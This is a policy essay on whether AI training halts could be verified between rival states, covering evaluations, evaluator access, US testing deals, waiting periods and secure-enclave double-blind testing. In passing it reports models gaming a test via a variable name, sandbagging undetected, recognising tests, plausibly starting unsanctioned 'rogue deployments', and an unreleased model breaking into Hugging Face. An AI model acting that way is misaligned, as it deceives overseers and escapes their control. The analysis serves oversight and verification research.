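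Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI's promise to halt ever took effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Smaller training runs continued. But OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework also lets development continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judges when it has done so, which means a complete halt and a partial slowdown can both count as compliance.

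OpenAI can also change its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it now that its models were reaching the Critical thresholds. The existing version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly and stays more protective than the rival. A company may have good reasons for such a clause, but in a treaty it would let one party's violation loosen everyone else's obligations.

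Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, describes its thresholds in words and attaches no named tests or scores to most of them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It concedes that people may disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and would like third parties to judge. It doesn't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, and in May Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

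The most measurable threshold in the Anthropic policy concerns AI research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate means about 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. To check this, an outsider would need the company's internal records and an agreed figure for normal progress, and no such figure exists. OpenAI's equivalent threshold includes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Inspectors could measure that more easily, but only after months of the acceleration the threshold is meant to prevent.

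In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its announcement was about whether its protections were good enough, unlike OpenAI's a week earlier, which was about what Astra could do. A treaty that used Anthropic's approach would require inspectors to test the safeguards as well as the model.

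### From a set of tasks to a verdict

An evaluation turns a question like "could this model help an expert design a new pathogen?" into tasks that the model can attempt and someone can grade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives enough detail to follow the steps and see where honest teams could disagree.

Testers first have to choose tasks. They can't build a biological weapon to test whether a model could help make one, so they use related scientific problems. OpenAI used four such problems for its Critical biology threshold, and at least three included unpublished laboratory data so that the model could not have seen the answers.

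| Task | Score that would suggest a crossing | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predict how mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predict which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predict which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

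Astra did not cross any of the four danger thresholds. OpenAI set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary and says that setting them was difficult. Another team acting in good faith might survey 14 other people and set different thresholds, or choose different tasks. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, recorded its highest score to date on one virology test, 57.8 per cent. On another biology test, Astra scored 61.6 per cent, below the 67.6 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a team had used only one of these tests, its judgement of how dangerous Astra was would have depended on which one it chose.

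Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one case, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that such memories had inflated the score, so it built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI also retired a protein-binding test after finding that some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a variable in the test software. It dropped several older cyber tests because models had reached the top of the scale. A treaty that named its tests in 2025 would by now be using tests that no longer distinguish between frontier models, and each replacement would reopen the negotiation over the trigger.

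Testers must also choose what resources to give the model. In OpenAI's hardest cyber assessment, Astra had the target's source code, debugging tools, web access, and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. A test limited to 30 hours would have recorded a successful attack only on the less protected build.

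Elicitation can change a score just as much. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and automatic marking can mistake a refusal for inability. On 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, Astra scored 48.4 per cent, or 63.5 per cent after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Testers can avoid this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has prepared to rarely refuse. Scores also depend on the quality of the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and plan long tasks. Scholefield and colleagues note that even rewording a prompt can significantly alter results.

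Teams must also decide how to count attempts. A model with an average success rate of 20 per cent on a task has a 67 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five tries. The second figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent.

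Test scores are hard to interpret without a human comparison. For the laboratory questions, OpenAI gave the test to 12 independent experts with doctorates and set its cut-off at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4 per cent. With so few experts, the cut-off depends mainly on the third- and fourth-highest scores, so replacing one or two people could move it. Astra scored far enough above the cut-off for this not to matter, but in a closer case the choice of experts could decide whether a company has to stop.

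OpenAI's staff and Irregular produced mixed evidence on whether Astra had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the company concluded that the model was Critical. Irregular saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges, including attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's lack of public internet access may explain part of the gap, as may differences in targets or time. Both results can be accurate, but they leave room for argument over whether Astra could break "many" hardened systems, the word used in OpenAI's definition.

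National AI institutes have had similar trouble with much easier tests. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint exercise that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results. Those institutes came from friendly countries and were testing a public model, and no halt depended on the outcome. American and Chinese testers would need to agree beforehand on the number of attempts, the tools, the time limits and the scoring, and the two sides could end up bargaining over any of these.

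### What a low score leaves open

If a model produces a working attack in a test, that proves it can, and a halt order can rest on that demonstration. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because it might succeed with a better scaffold, more time or further training. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it commits to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve. A clearance therefore needs renewing if the developer trains the model further or somebody publishes a better scaffold.

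A score of zero on a small test can't rule out substantial ability. If Astra could solve 35 per cent of challenges as hard as Irregular's top seven, it would still fail all seven about one time in 20 (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05).

Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti considers a poor result on a danger test good evidence of safety and a strong result weak evidence of danger, since a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. This reasoning applies to tests that are easier than causing the harm. Answering biology questions is easier than building a weapon, so a model that truly can't answer them is probably no help. Breaking into a real browser is the harm itself, or very close to it, so success is conclusive evidence of danger, but failure doesn't prove safety. A treaty could use easy tests to clear models and realistic ones to stop them. Most disputes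 would then concern models that did well on the easy tests but failed the realistic ones.

Righetti's inference also depends on the model trying to do well. Current models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when instructed to. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model is below the threshold, though a high score is still as convincing.

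OpenAI's framework offers two remedies when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Evaluators can use an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance, or they can make a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The estimate would at least give inspectors a number, though rival governments would probably disagree about how far above the observed score to set it.

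### Forty runs a year

The effect of these errors depends on how many models need testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers carry out 40 frontier training runs a year and two of the resulting models are over the threshold. The test catches 90 per cent of models over the threshold and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those below it.

The chance of catching both dangerous models is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the chance of missing at least one is 19 per cent a year and 88 per cent over ten such years. The other 38 models produce on average 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false halts a year, compared with about 1.8 justified ones. Roughly half of all halts would therefore be mistakes, and a government whose company had to stop could reasonably doubt the result.

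Testing each model more than once helps, but how much depends on whether the errors are independent, meaning that one team's mistake doesn't make another team's more likely. The table compares four rules. The middle column assumes fully independent errors. The next column assumes that half of all misses have a cause that affects every team, so 5 per cent of dangerous models go undetected however many teams test them. False alarms are assumed to be independent throughout.

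| Rule for ordering a halt | Chance of missing a crossing in a year, independent errors | Same, half of misses shared | False halts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team tests | 19% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Two teams, either can order a halt | 2% | 10% | 3.7 |
| Three teams, any one can order a halt | 0.2% | 10% | 5.4 |
| Three teams, two must agree | 6% | 11% | 0.3 |

If teams' errors are independent, adding a second team cuts the risk of a miss nearly tenfold but causes about two more false halts. A two-out-of-three rule reduces both misses and false halts compared with a single test. When half the misses have a common cause, extra teams soon stop helping, because the risk of a miss cannot fall below about 10 per cent. If the teams always make the same mistakes, the risk of a miss stays at 19 per cent and the number of false halts at 1.9, however many teams there are.

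Several teams could miss a capability for the same reason. They may use the same public question set, the same scaffold, or a helpful-only version that the developer prepared badly. They may all lack a tool that has not been invented yet. A model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test would mislead every team whose test it recognises.

The 90 per cent figure is hard to establish. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, testers would need models already known to be dangerous, and hardly any exist for most of the feared capabilities. They could instead re-test older models with later tools and count how often the verdict changes. That would give some idea of how much the original tests missed, but not of what the later tests still miss.

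### Lower lines, separate teams and the burden of proof

One response to these problems is to set the line well below the danger. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did this in principle by letting a model keep its existing level of protection if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy didn't put a number on that distance, but a treaty would have to. A margin could also catch models that haven't been shown to be dangerous. On the virus-shell test, where the line was 0.600, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 0.529. A safety margin of 0.1 would have put both models over the line, even though OpenAI considers the task only a stand-in for dangerous abilities.

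In the invented example, a lower line might raise the share of real crossings caught from 90 to 97 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 15 per cent. The yearly risk of a miss would fall to 6 per cent, but there would be nearly six false halts a year. Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare, and that many mistaken ones would strain any agreement. A treaty could reduce the strain by having the lower line trigger deeper testing, and allowing a halt only on the results of that testing. On these figures, about eight models a year would need it. The developer would have to accept some restrictions during the testing, as OpenAI did for 25 days in August, or a dangerous model would go on improving.

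Using several teams helps only if their methods differ. Two national institutes that run the same questions through the same software will repeat each other's errors. Teams that write their own tasks, build their own scaffolds and do their own elicitation make more independent errors, but their results are harder to compare, so the treaty needs a rule for combining them. If any one team could order a halt, the browser attack that OpenAI's experts saw would have been enough to stop Astra. Astra would have passed, because of Irregular's result, under a rule that required every team to see the model succeed against a fully hardened target.

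A more radical option is to reverse the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, argue that developers should supply "affirmative evidence of safety", rather than policymakers having to show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's recommendation of strong safety arguments goes in the same direction. If a regulator has to prove danger, a weak or inconclusive test lets development continue, so a developer gains from poor elicitation of the model's capabilities. If the developer has to prove safety, the same test stops development, so the developer has a reason to show that its elicitation was thorough. Reversing the burden would let fewer dangerous models through but delay more harmless ones.

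But the developer would rely on the same kinds of test, which still give only a lower bound on what a model can do. While models are weak, the developer can simply argue that they lack the ability. As models improve, that becomes harder to maintain, and the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work or that the model won't misbehave. Both are harder to measure than performance on a set of questions. Somebody also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. If American and Chinese assessors had to agree on every model, either country could block the other's companies indefinitely by remaining unconvinced, but if one country's assessors were enough, each country could approve its own companies' models.

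## Who gets to test each training run, and when?

Even a reliable test can lead to a halt only if evaluators know about every frontier training run, test each model while a halt would still matter, and test it again when the developer improves it. Missing one run in forty could be a serious failure, because a company trying to evade the rules would hide the model most likely to fail.

At present, companies largely control what evaluators see. In February and March 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how staff used it. But evaluators cannot tell from a model whether its owner has a better one. To find out, they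 would have to compare the company's list of training runs with what its chips had been doing, much as inspectors would at declared data centres.

### Five moments for a test

Before training starts, there is no model to test, but evaluators can record the run's planned size, check the training data and the site's security, and estimate the model's abilities from those of earlier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model, and again when they begin using it internally. An assessment before training would miss any ability that nobody predicted. It would help a treaty mainly by putting the run on a list that inspectors can later check against the chips.

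During training, evaluators can test saved checkpoints. A checkpoint from pre-training hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so it will usually score lower than the finished model would. Evaluators could ask for a short round of post-training on each checkpoint, but that takes time and would still give only a rough forecast of the finished model's abilities.

A training run can also continue for weeks while a slow test is under way. OpenAI needed 25 days to settle whether Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. During a test that long, a developer training at a steady pace for 100 days would do a quarter of the run's total computation. Pausing the run would avoid this, but if 100,000 H100s cost $30,000 each and last four years, 25 idle days would waste about $50 million of hardware, unless the company found other work for the chips. Quick automated tests at each checkpoint,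 with a long test only when a score jumps, would cost less but would miss abilities that only a long test reveals.

A test after post-training but before internal use measures the model when it is close to its full strength and staff do not yet rely on it. The test can miss abilities that appear later with better tools, but it is the last chance to stop the model from contributing to its successor.

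Testing before release is much more common. It can protect the public from criminals who would misuse the model, but by then the company may have been using it for weeks or months. For example, OpenAI was already restricting internal work on Astra 27 days before it released the model.

Testing has to continue after release because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as company governance, review major changes as they happen, and use automated monitoring for the rest.

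Few testers could keep up with this schedule. If developers did 40 frontier runs a year, the invented figure used earlier, and evaluators tested each model four times (at one checkpoint, before internal use, before release and after one upgrade), they would need 160 tests a year. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026.

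### Why internal use matters

Theft used to be the main danger from an unreleased model. Developers now use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

METR has tried to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised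 if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the choice of data. Anthropic's version of a capabilities index gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real.

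If the central estimate is right, a month of untested internal use now brings as much progress as two months did before. A halt triggered by a pre-release test could therefore stop a model only after it had helped design its replacement. Internal use also carries its own risks. METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission). It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust, but expected that to change within months.

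Even evaluators with very good access can be late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, so a halt tied to that threshold would have started about sixteen weeks late and would have rested on a finding that a crossing was only plausible.

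### What each level of access can establish

Evaluators who reach a model in time may still learn little if they can only send it questions. The table lists what they gain from deeper access.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What a developer could still conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | That the model, as the company serves it, can do a harmful thing | Abilities behind refusals, and which model is answering |
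| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it rarely refuses | Whether staff use a stronger version |
| The weights | Whether results hold on the evaluator's own machines, how much further training adds, and whether a later copy is identical | Other models |
| The training pipeline | Whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, and which runs come next | Runs missing from the records |
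| An office inside the company | Whether daily practice matches the records | Work that staff keep away from the evaluators |

Deeper access matters most when a test result is negative, because the evaluator then has to rule out other explanations, such as that the model refused the task, recognised the test or was a weakened copy. METR's assessment of the four companies included the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, which can help show whether a model recognised the test.

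Company documents can expose weak arguments, but reviewers may need other evidence to judge the risk. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model, led METR to accept that the risk was very low.

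An evaluator with an office in the company can follow up on things that no document mentions. In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He calls embedding them the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. A treaty between rivals would need something close to the fourth, since each government would assume that the other might order its companies to lie.

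Deeper access also creates more opportunities for theft. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The second method would require both sides to trust the AI system.

### What the American arrangements oblige companies to do

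On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can test models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and officials from across the government can take part, including in classified settings. Under the published terms, improvements after a test are voluntary. The terms mention no power for CAISI to stop a release and no duty for developers to tell it about a training run.

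President Trump then signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the scheme as voluntary. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and Trump put off signing it after industry objections, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A test as long as OpenAI's work on Astra would leave only five of the 30 days to act on the result. The White House also decided not to publish its framework for vetting models, Forlini (2026) reported in August in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

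The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more of a model's life. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies should have four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them: the company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. Assessing the controls may not involve testing any model. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

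Anthropic has gone further than the accord. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

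These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked that review altogether, although it made no redactions. The new terms also let METR tell readers when Anthropic has used its right to redact. METR did so in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosing that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Readers could see the conclusions and a description of what was missing, but could not check most of the reasoning.

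### Criticisms and replies

All of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, and METR acknowledges that this affects its work. Any of the four companies it assessed could have left silently before approving the use of its information. METR also sometimes held back unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, partly because it relies on good relations with the companies. It stands by its findings and points out that no company had the right to approve the published report. But under a treaty, letting a company leave silently when a test went badly would defeat the purpose of the test.

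Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal accreditation, but the objection is correct. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it doesn't want them to hold shares in the company. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models.

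Brundage and colleagues favour a private auditing profession. They would have an independent body oversee the auditors, make auditors disclose their financial ties, and require a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, doubts that this is the quickest route, because with only about five frontier developers a government-run service could be faster and more independent. It was commenting on a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so developers would benefit from overloading the testers.

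*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that evaluators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Anthropic replies that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and it has said that the November redactions removed material that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, because a detailed public account of how AI speeds up research would probably help competitors, including Chinese ones, speed up theirs.

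### Fourteen days or ninety

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposes a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would end eleven days before evaluators could finish a test as long as the one OpenAI needed for Astra. A 60-day wait would leave time for two teams to run tests of that length one after the other, and a 90-day wait would leave time for three. Anthropic's wait also ends after 14 days whatever a test has found, so the commitment delays use of the model but doesn't make it depend on the result.

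In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days, even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and calls the 14-day wait a first small step. Häggström's calculation assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits and that their effects are additive.

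*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate the delays. If developers applied a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and the longer-wait estimate assumes the wait covers every small improvement to a model. By contrast, postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. On these figures, controls on internal use matter far more than the start date of any one run.

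Lifland thinks a 14-day wait is worthwhile, especially as practice, but he wants a longer one and an international slowdown. He would also rather limit the compute companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Inspectors could verify such a limit by accounting for chips, without testing for dangerous capabilities, though they would have to separate research from other work. Both men think the government should be able to block internal use as well as release. Lifland expects disputes over these decisions to be unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment.

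A waiting period also needs a definition of when training ends. Developers keep adjusting a model after its main run, so they could count small upgrades as the same model and start using each one immediately. The announcement lets Anthropic define when training ends, which models advance the frontier, and which research aims at capability instead of safety, though METR's staff could ask to see internal usage records.

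### What a rival state could accept

These arrangements work, as far as they do, because the people involved answer to the same courts, press and government. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department and can draw on national security officials for its tests. China would have little reason to trust CAISI's clearance of an American model, and good reason to deny it access to unreleased Chinese models. The US would view a Chinese state laboratory in the same way.

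Embedded evaluators would be even harder for countries to exchange. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, but those examiners work for the government that regulates the bank. A Chinese inspector with employee-like access to Anthropic would see the information that Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish for fear of helping competitors. The American government would probably forbid this access even if Anthropic agreed.

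The United States can already test some Chinese models without a treaty because their developers publish the weights. CAISI, for example, has evaluated models from DeepSeek. But publication comes after internal use, so this access comes too late to stop a model from helping to build the next one. China has no equivalent access to the best models of American companies that keep those weights secret.

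Answers-only access reveals the least, so rivals might accept it first. Each side's testers could question the other's new model from a supervised site before internal use began. The developer would hand over a hash of the weights, and data-centre inspectors could later check that the model in use had the same hash. This would show that the testers had questioned the same model, but refusals could still hide its abilities. If the developer's government agreed to provide a version without safeguards, it would give a rival's experts a tool for devising cyberattacks, at least during the test.

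A fixed waiting period would be easier to agree on, because it applies equally to both sides and requires neither to hand over a model. Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors might see from power readings when a large training run ended, but a model doing AI research afterwards is running inference, which looks much the same from outside as answering customers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need records of what staff asked the model to do, which describe the company's research.

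## Can dangerous-capability tests be secret and still convince a rival?

A government that tests a rival's model puts its own secrets at risk as well as the developer's. Tests of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon come with answers and marking notes that could help a person build one, and states classify much of that knowledge. Developers who have seen the questions can also train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. Leaks usually inflate scores, but a developer facing a halt would want a low score, and could train its model to get the leaked questions wrong while keeping the underlying ability.

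Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but a government that hears only that its company's model failed a secret test has little reason to stop the company.

| Secret | Who wants to hide it | From whom, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, answers and marking notes | The testing state | From the developer, who could train on them, and from anyone who could misuse them |
| Weights, and the code that runs the model | The developer and its government | From the testers, who could copy them |
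| The model's answers to dangerous questions | Both states | From third countries and criminals, because a correct answer may be a recipe |
| How capable the model is | The developer's government | From the rival's armed forces and companies |

Even with these secrets kept, both sides must be able to confirm that the model tested is the one the company actually uses, that the agreed test ran unaltered, and that the reported result is true. Scher and Thiergart think engineers have nearly solved these problems in theory for basic tests, though perhaps not on existing chips.

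Dangerous-capability tests can't keep a model's abilities completely secret, because a halt depends on a verdict, and knowing that a model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks is useful military intelligence. But the parties can limit how much the verdict reveals. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a score out of 200 carries less than eight. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer can accept test questions it never sees if the test can output only a pass or fail. At one bit per test, a tester would need eight trillion tests to copy a one-terabyte model.

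### Fixing the test in advance

Suppose an American institute writes 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses to test a Chinese company's model. The two governments agree on a threshold of 120 correct answers.

Before the test, the institute adds a long random number to the question file and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the result. The random number prevents anyone from confirming a guess about the file's contents by hashing the guess. The company publishes a hash of its model's weights. Neither side can then change a question or a weight unnoticed.

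The company must fix its model's weights before the test questions reach its machines. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) bases its auditing protocol on this order, with the auditor choosing the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights.

A matching hash shows that the test hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that the questions are sensible or that nobody leaked them beforehand. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) considers a developer that proves its score on a private benchmark, and calls such results "information-free in a vacuum".

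The hash of the weights also goes out of date quickly. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and any modification changes the hash. They suggest tamper-proof records of each change, which might show that a new model differs only slightly from the tested one. The parties would still have to agree on how much change requires a new test.

### Running the test inside protected hardware

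The Confidential Computing feature of many recent chips runs a program in a sealed area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and uses the key to sign a report of exactly which software is running. In the example, the test would go like this:

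1. The two governments agree on a short program. It accepts a model and a question file, checks both against the published hashes, counts the correct answers, reports "over" or "under", and erases everything.
2. One side starts the program in an enclave. Each side checks the chip's signature and confirms that the software in the signed report is the agreed program.
3. The company sends its weights and the institute sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
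4. The model answers 131 questions correctly. The enclave signs a statement that this model, on this test, was "over".
5. The enclave shuts down. The institute has not seen the weights, the company has not seen the questions, and neither knows that the score was 131.

In real tests, both sides usually have secret code as well as secret data. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts can call only approved functions. Those functions do ordinary arithmetic and can't send data out of the enclave.

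The first trial of a secure-enclave evaluation across two organisations took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how staff from the British AI institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and five rows of biology questions as harmless stand-ins. The trial took 28 minutes, most of which the participants spent agreeing on the computation.

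In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors because their enclave did not support AI chips. They had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 58.9 per cent for an uncompressed copy. A similar drop on a dangerous-capability test could put a model below the threshold for a halt.

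Google DeepMind went furthest, with tests of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on confidential prompts, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026. One set of prompts came from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and another from Singapore's AI institute. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, ran the MLCommons test. The prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they mainly tested whether the model would give harmful answers. A capability trigger depends on the most that a model can do, which is harder to measure.

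The pilot also relied on much more trust than rivals would have. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report. AVERI accepted that some of the code would stay closed to inspection, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's answers and marked them. That is reasonable for a non-profit checking a chatbot, but in a weapons test it would give the rival a set of expert answers.

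Model size is another limit. The pilot used one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 of these chips at one byte per weight. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet work across several chips.

### Whose chip?

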